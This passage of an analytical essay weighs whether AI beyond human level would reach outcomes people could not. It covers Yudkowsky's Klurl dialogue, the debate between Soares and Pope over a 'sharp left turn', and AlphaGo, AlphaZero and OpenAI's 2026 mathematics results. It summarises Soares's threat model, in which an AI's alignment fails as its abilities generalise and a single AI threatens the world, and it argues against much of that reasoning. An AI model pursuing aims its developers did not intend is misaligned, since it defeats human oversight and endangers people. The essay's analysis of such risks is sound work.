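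| Why the creatures can't build a nuclear weapon | Klurl's answer |
|---|---|
| Their bodies can't supply the energy to spin a centrifuge, and their hands would tear apart | They can burn fuel or use sunlight, and build stronger hands |
| None of them lives long enough to learn all the necessary skills | They can share the work |
| A thousand of them can't cooperate on a project that none of them fully understands | Each needs to understand only the neighbouring tasks, and markets can link the tasks together |
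| They can't multiply large numbers in their heads | They can use external aids |
| They can't inspect or rewrite their own brains | They can teach one another mathematics and ways of testing ideas, which would improve their thinking more slowly |

All these theorems are roughly true of a single naked human. Klurl's answers add tools, other people and inherited methods, which people used to overcome the obstacles. He complains more generally that Trapaucius stops thinking as soon as he finds an obstacle, and never asks what creatures that wanted to get past it would try next.

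Klurl gives two replies to the argument from slow progress. The first is that sudden acceleration has a precedent, since every machine child goes through it on first gaining the ability to improve its own mind. The second comes after Trapaucius reveals that the creatures' brains run on parts ten million times slower than a machine's, so they can do far less thinking in 20,000 years than a machine could. Klurl answers that the same correction applies to the past, so the creatures needed much less thought than he had supposed to get from fire to bows. And 20,000 years is still long enough for about 60 trillion sequential mental steps, at roughly 100 a second.

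Klurl also points out that machines exist. The machines have a legend that creatures of flesh built the first of them, and Klurl knows no other reasonable explanation. He concludes that any proof that such creatures can't build advanced technology must have a flaw. Any observer with modern science would have similar evidence, because the observer would come from a civilisation that had begun without technology. Because of this observation selection effect, the evidence shows that such a civilisation can develop advanced technology, but not how often this happens.

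An observer 20,000 years ago could also have found evidence that progress was accelerating. By Paige and Perreault's counts, the number of steps in toolmaking rose much faster after 600,000 years ago than before. If it had kept such records, the observer would have had reason to doubt that progress would continue at its old average rate, but little reason to expect rockets within the next 20,000 years.

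The machines arrive to find a civilisation with the internet. Some of the dialogue's readers complained that this result settles nothing, because Yudkowsky chose an outcome he already knew. Klurl thinks of divided labour and markets because his author has read history. One reader parodied the dialogue with two characters arguing over what number a random number generator will produce. The first gives silly reasons why it won't be 8,888,888,888, and the second refutes them all. The number then comes up, but the refutations had never made it likely. The reader also asked why Klurl should worry about creatures that sharpen rocks rather than ones that build dams or spin webs. Another pointed out that if someone seeded many planets like Earth with simple life, very few might ever produce a technological civilisation.

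Klurl's defenders reply that he never predicts nuclear weapons. He claims only that Trapaucius can't rule them out, and says that one can sometimes do better "merely by saying 'I don't know'". A single counterexample refutes an impossibility theorem, and one from real history is better than an invented one because readers can be sure that it is possible.

The defence works against Trapaucius's theorems, but Klurl also rushes to the planet and wants to raise the ship's shields, which would take a lot of resources. He says that calling the risk small would be claiming to know too much. A precaution against an unlikely danger can be worthwhile if the loss would be great enough. But nobody can rule out danger from beavers either, so he needs a reason to single out these creatures. The best one in the story is that they used one tool to make another, which beavers don't do. That justifies looking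 more closely, and perhaps raising the shields, but an observer couldn't tell from it whether the chance of nuclear weapons was one in ten or one in a million.

### What apes lack and we have

The ape's total failure to foresee civilisation does not show that people would fail as badly to understand minds above their own. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Hanson makes this point in reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Hanson argues that a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds in general. People can think abstractly, and they can draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

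Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Vinding also quotes, tests the claim on an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star to use all its energy. Naam says that physics can set limits on how much such a brain could compute, that the speed of light would delay messages between several of them, and that game theory and evolutionary theory imply competition among the patterns of information inside.

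The physical limit is easy to estimate. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a computer using all of it at that temperature could erase no more than

3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷

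bits a second. A colder computer, or one that avoided erasing bits, could do more with the same energy. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a computer there would take more than eight years to answer a question from one here.

No ape could make such calculations about us, but this asymmetry is less reassuring than Naam suggests, because knowing the limit on how much a machine can compute doesn't let us predict what it will compute. Game theory has a similar weakness. We can use it to find the best reply to every option on a list, but strong uncontainability is about options missing from the list. A castle builder in 1100 could have reasoned perfectly about ladders, tunnels and battering rams and still built walls that cannon would later knock down.

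The tenth-century scholar could also think abstractly and knew logic, geometry and something about trade, but he still could not have recognised an air conditioner from its blueprint. We have far better theories than he did, but our position is probably more like his than like the ape's. We can ask the question, set some limits on the answer and understand many explanations given to us, but still be badly wrong about particular plans.

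### Predicting the moves and predicting the winner

A person can predict that a chess player will win without being able to predict the player's moves. A spectator who barely knows the rules can look up both players' ratings. If one player is rated 400 points higher, the Elo formula gives that player an expected score of about 91 points from 100 games. The spectator doesn't need to understand the moves, because the ratings summarise the results of earlier games.

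An observer 20,000 years ago could have made a forecast of this sort about people. By then people had spread from Africa as far as Australia, where many of the largest animals had died out, although researchers disagree about how much hunting contributed. Without imagining ploughs or rifles, the observer could reasonably have predicted that people would keep outcompeting other large animals for land and food, and this would have been correct.

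A beginner's chess moves can surprise a grandmaster, so surprising moves alone don't show that a player is likely to win. Arbital notes that an agent may be hard to predict only because it searches possibilities that people find hard to handle, and that it may still be less competent than they are overall.

Ratings also apply only to the kind of contest that produced them. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a chess game in the real world, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or switching the pieces when nobody is looking. The higher-rated player may be worse at these. Winning at chess also has an agreed meaning. The hunter-gatherers of 20,000 years ago, however, were not trying to reach the Moon, so even a correct forecast that they would get what they wanted would not have included a Moon landing.

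Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the chess comparison when they say the outcome of building superhuman AI is an easy call. Chess forecasters have the results of many thousands of games, all played under the same rules by opponents with the same aim. Nobody has a record like that for contests without rules between people and a more intelligent agent.

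## Whether AI development resembles human evolution

Without a record of such contests, some forecasters rely on the one case they have, in which humans pulled ahead of every other animal. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses it to predict what he calls a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work far outside the situations in its training. It will then master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He also expects its alignment to fail at the same moment. (An AI is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended.)

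Soares relies on human evolution for both predictions. Natural selection did not select humans for skill at rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon. With machines, they also far exceeded other animals in speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. As for alignment, natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet their human descendants invented condoms. Soares means a general intelligence of "the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't", not an AI that rewrites its own code, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

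The transfer premise is that AI would have more of whatever separated humans from chimpanzees. It fails if that difference was a single fix for a flaw that AI development doesn't share.

Soares also argues, without relying on evolution, that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so a system that learns them in one field can apply them in others. But he calls humans the "one real example" of intelligence developing. He knows that critics credit human success to culture, or doubt that humans were so far above the trend, and he declines to argue the point in that essay.

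### Learning that died with the learner

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the objection about culture precise. It starts from the fact that animals learn throughout their lives but lose what they learn when they die. Only their genes reach the next generation, and natural selection changes those slightly each time.

Learning is much faster than natural selection. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for every one that natural selection makes to the species. Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would add more than 100,000 adjustments per generation and so advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. These figures are rough, and the comparison depends on one adjustment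 to a brain being worth at least as much as one round of natural selection, which nobody has measured.

On this account, human progress sped up because humans found a way around an enormous waste in evolution. Each brain learns from scratch for decades and is then lost, and natural selection makes only one adjustment to the species in that time. Pope finds no comparable waste in AI training. Developers train a large network directly by gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, and the network keeps the results.

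Researchers have tried training AI at two levels, as in evolution, but with a far smaller difference in computing between the levels. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing for the inner level as for the outer one. Other researchers later removed almost all the inner computing and got about the same performance.

Developers usually do start a new model from scratch, which might seem to waste what the old one learned. But they also tend to give the new model much more computing power. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used

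1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest. Perfect reuse of that computing would therefore add only about 11 percent. Even if each model used just twice as much as the last, perfect reuse would only double the total, which is far from a factor of 100,000.

Pope argues that if we know why human progress sped up, and AI development lacks that cause, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will improve. He gives the example of a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted landmines in place of hubcaps, so other manufacturers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

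He does not rule out rapid progress. AI systems could speed up AI research or collect useful data much faster than people do. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a way of learning thousands of times faster than anything before it.

### Why the other channels filled up

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) argues that Pope's version of evolutionary history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals inherit much more than genes. Young animals copy their parents, a mother's hormones affect her embryos, and beavers leave dams that change the conditions in which later beavers live. Since so many species evolved ways to pass on information, Kulveit finds it odd that such a large gain from doing so would have remained unused.

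He gives the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual do so. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and he thinks they could transmit a great deal from parent to offspring. But apes are usually worse than children at copying others' methods, so the presence of these neurons doesn't show that they transmit a great deal.

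Pope replied that all these channels were already roughly full. A full channel gives each generation a fixed advantage, but the advantage doesn't grow.

Suppose genes add 1 unit of useful information per generation and a lifetime of learning adds 1,000. In one species, parents can hand down at most 50 units in total, so each generation replaces the old 50 with 50 of its own. In another, each generation hands down 5 percent of what it learns, which is also 50 units, in addition to everything earlier generations left. The table shows how much each species has inherited, leaving out what its living members have learned for themselves.

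| Generations | Channel with a limit of 50 units | Learning that accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | 60 | 510 |
| 100 | 150 | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 51,000 |

After 1,000 generations, both species have 1,000 units from their genes. The first has another 50 from its parents, while the second has another 50,000 from its culture. The two species are identical after one generation, so the fact that many animals teach or copy is not by itself evidence against Pope's argument.

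The calculation assumes that nobody loses what earlier generations handed down. If each generation lost 1 percent of its inherited culture, the stock would stop growing at 5,000 units, where the 50 units lost equal the 50 gained. The total after 1,000 generations would then be about 6,000 instead of 51,000. Culture adds this much only if people copy very reliably or keep rediscovering what they lose.

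Pope's reply doesn't explain why other species had a limit and humans escaped it, which he said was not the main purpose of his essay. But the answer affects what we should expect from AI, and Kulveit has the better argument about it. He imagines a world in which an animal that exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises its reproductive success by half. Animals there might have plenty of capacity for copying but lack the string. If one of them stumbled on it, their reproductive success would rise suddenly, with no increase in capacity.

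Symbolic language might have been such a discovery. Kulveit compares it to plugging a modem into each end of an old telephone line. The wires could always carry more data than voice calls used, and the modems made that capacity available at once.

If human ancestors mainly lacked capacity, language models may already be past the equivalent point, since they can take in huge amounts of text. If the ancestors instead lacked something more like a piece of code, AI systems may lack another such piece and improve suddenly when they get it. Children's talent for learning doesn't show which is true, because it could be a result of culture as well as a cause of it. Human genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations.

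Kulveit also doubts that AI development is free of waste. If a person explained something new to GPT-4, that information was lost when they opened another conversation, much as what an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Nothing in training resembles an animal's death as closely. Many AI products now store notes between conversations, but these don't change the network's parameters. How much this waste matters depends on whether a system learns anything worth keeping while in use.

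### What an explained case is still worth

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disputes Pope's inference rather than his account of the history. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023) argues that an event can still be evidence even if we know why it happened. Past cases nearly always have different causes from the case being forecast, so Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Mowshowitz thinks even EVO-Inc. is informative, because if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, we should trust car companies less.

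Mowshowitz also argues that if civilisation had developed over millions of years, with slow and steady gains, people would surely have treated that as a reason to expect slow and steady gains from AI. He infers that the actual history must be evidence for the opposite.

Pope replied in the comments on the response. He argued that once culture could accumulate, the human speed-up was almost certain, whether or not learning systems generally tend to take sharp turns. On his account, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the speed-up is not evidence for such a tendency. He added that most pairs of facts are unrelated in this way, such as the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme.

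Pope can accept the point about a different history without giving up his conclusion, because a history that didn't happen could have been strong evidence even if the actual one is almost no evidence. Suppose someone gives the general tendency a probability of 50 percent, and thinks the human speed-up was certain if the tendency exists and 98 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing the speed-up raises their probability only to 50.5 percent, while seeing slow and steady gains would have reduced it to zero.

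But the figure of 98 percent requires confidence in Pope's explanation. Someone persuaded by Kulveit might give that explanation a 60 percent chance of being right. If it is wrong and there is no general tendency either, they might give the speed-up only a 30 percent chance. The probability of the speed-up without a general tendency is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72,

and seeing it raises their 50 percent to 58. These inputs are guesses, but they show why uncertainty about culture leaves evolution with some weight as evidence. It is not much, and certainly not enough for the confidence with which Soares predicts a sharp left turn.

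Mowshowitz later conceded part of the point. He wrote that if the human result was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He thinks people bring up evolution because most of them would not have found those mechanisms obvious without seeing the result.

### Learning without new material

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for a mechanism that AI might share with humans. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the human genome to the code that sets up a learning system, and a lifetime of learning to training. In this comparison, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for better settings.

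But Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Science needs people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument covers the sharing, which language models do well. Byrnes argues that a system that could also select good ideas and build on them could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them anything new to read. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, also improves without new examples, but it can determine who won by applying the rules of the game. Proof-checking software can provide similar feedback in mathematics. People developed mathematics without such software, and they can also judge whether ideas make sense in law, business or military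 strategy, where answers can't be checked as reliably.

Pope does not think this requires a new kind of mind. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can produce many answers, pick the best, train on those and repeat. But in most fields the system's scores for its answers eventually stop matching their real quality, and further rounds no longer help. Byrnes replies that people's judgement improves with practice, even without an outside check. The two therefore disagree less about human history than about how hard it is to build a system whose judgement keeps improving.

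Byrnes replaces the comparison with evolution by a story about a demigod called Ev, who stands for AI developers. She designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, gives people drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa and then leaves them alone. When she returns in 2025, she is surprised to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. AI developers may be similarly surprised by what their systems do. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more, so he rejects the idea that all the surprises came from a single step into science.

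The story avoids Pope's objection because Ev designs people directly instead of selecting them over many generations. But it supports the precedent argument less than it seems to, because people's brains hardly changed while Ev was away. If an AI at the human level could learn in this way, it might eventually know far more than people do now, but people might also come to know that much.

Byrnes would bet on the change being more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. A commenter on his guide expects progress to be smooth because improvement takes so much computing. The commenter cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing needed to train a model rises with the 20th power of its accuracy. A 10 percent improvement would then take nearly seven times as much computing (1.1²⁰). Byrnes answers that AI can also improve by learning on its own,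 just as humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons without larger brains.

He wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI systems could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. He joked that this might already be out of date, and we can't infer from his claim what the systems of late 2026 can do.

### Differences that remain

The comparison still has defenders. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his 2025 book with Yudkowsky uses an analogy to human evolution. The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, states that gradient descent and natural selection both blindly adjust a system's inner parameters until its outward behaviour meets some requirement. The supplement also accepts that the results differ, as its title indicates.

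*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, proposes comparing AI developers with animal breeders. This comparison reflects that developers choose what to select for and can change their minds. The essay *Against most AI risk analogies* complains more broadly that people who reject a comparison between AI and Google Maps examine the comparison with chimpanzees less strictly. They reject the first because developers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line, the way programmers wrote Google Maps. But developers don't produce AI systems the way evolution produced humans either.

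The table lists the main differences and which way each one cuts.

| Difference | Effect on the speed of progress | Effect on new kinds of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems learn from human culture | Faster at first, but they can't repeat the gain from starting to accumulate culture | Unclear: they start with more knowledge than any person, but it consists of human ideas |
| Developers can copy a trained system | Faster, because nothing has to die with the learner | Little by itself, because copies add numbers |
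| AI systems can run faster than brains | Faster, except where they have to wait for the world | Helps where a result has a deadline |
| Engineers select for usefulness | Faster, but probably with fewer sudden jumps | Helps if users want discoveries, less if they want familiar work done cheaply |
| People already exist | Either way: people supply laboratories and factories but can also compete or intervene | Harder, because the result must be out of reach for people, not just for apes |

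The first difference is less reassuring than Pope suggests. Another commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that an AI may need a certain depth of understanding before it can make good use of what people have written. Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to use when they crossed the equivalent threshold, but an AI would have the whole internet, so it could gain more. This is possible, but nobody has shown that such a sharp threshold exists, and a system might instead understand a little more of the internet with each improvement.

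Copying a neural network prevents the loss of knowledge that occurs when a person dies. The copy immediately has everything the original learned, while a human teacher needs years to pass on part of what she knows. But in Henrich's model of culture, a larger group helps because its members make different attempts. Identical copies that try the same thing add much less, so developers would have to give them different tasks or starting points.

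Speed also helps less when experiments take time. A third commenter on the essay imagines an AI planning an experiment in one hour that a person would need a week to plan. The AI's plan has a 75 percent chance of success and the person's has 50 percent, but either experiment takes three weeks to run. The person's whole attempt takes 28 days and the AI's about 21, so their chances of success per day are

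50% ÷ 28 ≈ 1.8% and 75% ÷ 21 ≈ 3.6%.

The AI thinks far faster but makes progress only twice as fast. It would gain more in mathematics or programming, where it can test many ideas without waiting weeks for each result.

Selection by engineers should make sudden jumps less likely. Natural selection could leave a large inefficiency in place for millions of years, while engineers look for inefficiencies and have a financial reason to fix them. Kulveit's example of forgotten conversations shows that engineers don't fix every inefficiency immediately. Engineers can also reward intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only as a means to reproduction.

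An AI would face competitors with science and organised states, whereas early humans faced none. This difference matters most for Soares's prediction that one team's AI could threaten the world more or less alone. He used human evolution to answer critics who expect a government or other large organisation to have a slightly weaker AI that could hold the team's AI back. But humans outcompeted the other animals as a species, through many people sharing what they learned, not as single individuals. The closest parallel is a population of AI systems that together outmatch humanity. Thousands of copies of one system might form such a population, but that possibility comes from the ease of copying software, and human evolution provides no example of it.

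### Speed and new kinds of outcomes

Most of this dispute is about speed, and the human precedent is weak evidence about how quickly AI will improve. Human culture grew quickly compared with genetic evolution, but the long delay before farming shows that its growth was not sudden. If Pope's explanation is right, even that speed-up came from reducing a kind of waste that AI training mostly lacks. AI could still improve very quickly by contributing to its own development, but the evidence for that has to come from AI research.

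The speed of AI progress does not determine whether it brings new kinds of outcomes. If AI systems improved steadily for 30 years and then achieved something that no number of people could have achieved, that achievement would be as new as if they had improved over a weekend. An AI that went overnight from doing no research to doing the work of a million scientists would transform the economy, but it might produce only what a million more scientists would have produced.

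Pope believes that the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly and that these improvements didn't matter much until culture could accumulate. If accumulation were all that mattered, AI systems would gain no decisive advantage over people by being more intelligent, since people already accumulate knowledge. But the apes raised among people were exposed to human culture and added nothing to it, so the quality of the mind mattered too.

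The transfer premise is therefore plausible for AI systems that are better than people at understanding others' discoveries and working out what to try next. It is much less plausible for systems whose only advantages are greater speed, memory for more text and a larger number of copies.

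## What AI systems beyond human level have produced

Some AI systems already choose their next step better than any person, at least in board games, and in 2026 others solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. We can therefore test their results directly for absence, reach and open-endedness, treating people as the earlier agents.

### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. A Go board has only 361 points, so anyone could have played the move, but people may have been unable to discover that it was good.

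In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. To do this, they generated 58 billion positions that could have arisen but didn't. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions stayed much the same for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also tried more new moves. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average improved play less than familiar ones, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better decisions afterwards.

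An AI program did the judging, so players who memorised openings from such programs would score well. That may explain much of the rise. But the programs beat all human players, so their estimates are probably the best available.

The 66 flat years are the more interesting result, because thousands of professionals were studying the game full time and, on this measure, had stopped improving. They improved once they had AI to learn from, much as the chimpanzees in Zambia learned from a trained companion what none of them had invented. But 66 years is far short of unlimited time, so the reach test remains undecided for Go.

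### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, for chess ideas that people lacked, and tested whether people could learn them.

They represented an idea as a list of numbers *v*, one for each unit in a layer of AlphaZero's network. A position contains more of the idea if its pattern of activity in that layer lies further in the direction of *v*. For each idea, a computer looked for a *v* that met certain conditions, such as scoring higher along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along one it rejected, while making the sum

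|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

as small as possible. Minimising this sum sets many of the numbers to zero, which helps to keep unrelated information out. When the researchers tried the method on ideas that chess players already have names for, it often needed only ten examples to find them. Pushing the network's activity in the direction of *v* also made AlphaZero better at puzzles about that idea.

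They then discarded most of the ideas they found. They kept an idea only if it both contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games and could be learned from examples by another AI program.

Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one slightly lower. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

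| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, lures the opponent into chasing it away with a pawn, and retreats to a square the bishop could have reached directly. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king, which allows a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the final square, and called the detour clever after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Teaching failed to convey another idea, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles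 missed it in a later one.

The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the lesson, the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group attempted both sets without the lesson. The researchers also kept only ideas that could be taught to another program, so the study can't show that all of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable, though it does count against the view that a stronger mind's ideas must be beyond human understanding.

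The fact that people can learn an idea from an AI system is little evidence that they could have found it themselves, because learning an idea is easier than finding it. Still, chess players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. They weren't ready to combine these against their own rules of thumb, but it looks like a population of strong players could eventually have found their way to doing so.

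### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a better place than board games to look for new kinds of outcomes because it isn't confined to a single game, but some claims of AI breakthroughs in it have been false. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. Because those solutions already existed, they fail even the absence test.

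Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a fairer trial. AI companies tend to announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, so Bloom chose the problems in advance. From 652 problems still open in August 2026, he picked the most difficult and interesting, whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These became 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time, no internet and no human help. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

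GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of $300 per attempt, or about $10,000 per solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, while 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed. Its first two successes were not luck, since it solved one of those conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

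Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described AI breakthroughs of this level as "real but still fairly uncommon". That description was soon out of date, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and the checks on them

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly nine groups of results per hundred problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated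 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is intractable. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) also lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Mathematicians had known only that the minimum was five, six or seven.

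The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs.

A Lean proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, has a different flaw. Anders Hansen and colleagues found that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably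 does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs.

The most thorough outside check so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, which is half of a famous prize problem. Five physicists spent about two weeks checking that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

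Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans have apparently understood almost none of the October proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. On first reading, she thought the proof might have been written by someone on psychedelics, and complained that it named earlier work without discussing it properly.

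That complaint is about bad writing and isn't evidence that the ideas are beyond human grasp. At least one expert, Bloom, has already improved on the explanation of one of Astra's five solutions. Erdős had conjectured in 1931 that if *n* whole numbers have subsets that all add up to different totals, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has this property, and its largest member, 7, is 7/16 of 2⁴. Astra disproved the conjecture by using matrices to show that the fraction can be made as small as anyone likes. While trying to follow the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

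### Unfamiliar ideas or familiar ones

One of Astra's five solutions is a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which had been open since 1962. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points. The case *k* = 3 is easy. Six lines among ten points have twelve ends, so two of the lines must share a point, and two lines that share a point form the only tree with three points.

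Astra's proof works by counting. Suppose the graph has *m* lines. Go through every possible ordering of its points, and in each one count how many points are joined to the first. Either end of a line can come first, and the remaining *n* − 1 points can then follow in (*n* − 1)! orders, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. The total is therefore 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. The hard part is an argument, building the tree up step by step, that a graph without the tree can't have a total above (*k* − 2)*n*!. This gives

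2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, so *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

A graph with more lines than this must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It counts the same things in two ways, which is a common technique in mathematics, and nothing in it seems beyond a person who happened to think of counting these particular things. It is remarkable that nobody tried this in more than sixty years, but that doesn't show that nobody could have.

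The unit-distance problem required more advanced mathematics. Erdős had conjectured roughly how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians believed that square grids were close to the best arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had found better arrangements, in a proof that outside mathematicians then checked. Best AI Tools lists the proof's methods, which were existing ones from algebraic number theory that nobody had connected with such an elementary question about distances. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credited the model with "original ingenious ideas".

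Human mathematicians also make many of their discoveries by recombining known methods, so an AI that does the same may still be doing first-rate work. But such results are unlikely to pass the reach test, and some are less original than they seemed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof fails the reach test, because more people of the same ability would have been enough.

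One of the five Erdős solutions, Astra's proof of problem 571, could turn out differently. The problem concerns how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern. Bloom considers the proof the most difficult of the five and expects it will take time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

| Result | Absent before? | Out of people's reach? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
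| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes | Undecided | Not beyond Go |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | As combinations | Probably not | Not beyond chess |
| Unit-distance disproof | Yes | Probably not | Some early signs |
| Erdős–Sós proof | Yes | Probably not | Too early to tell |
| Proof of problem 571 | Yes | Unknown | Too early to tell |
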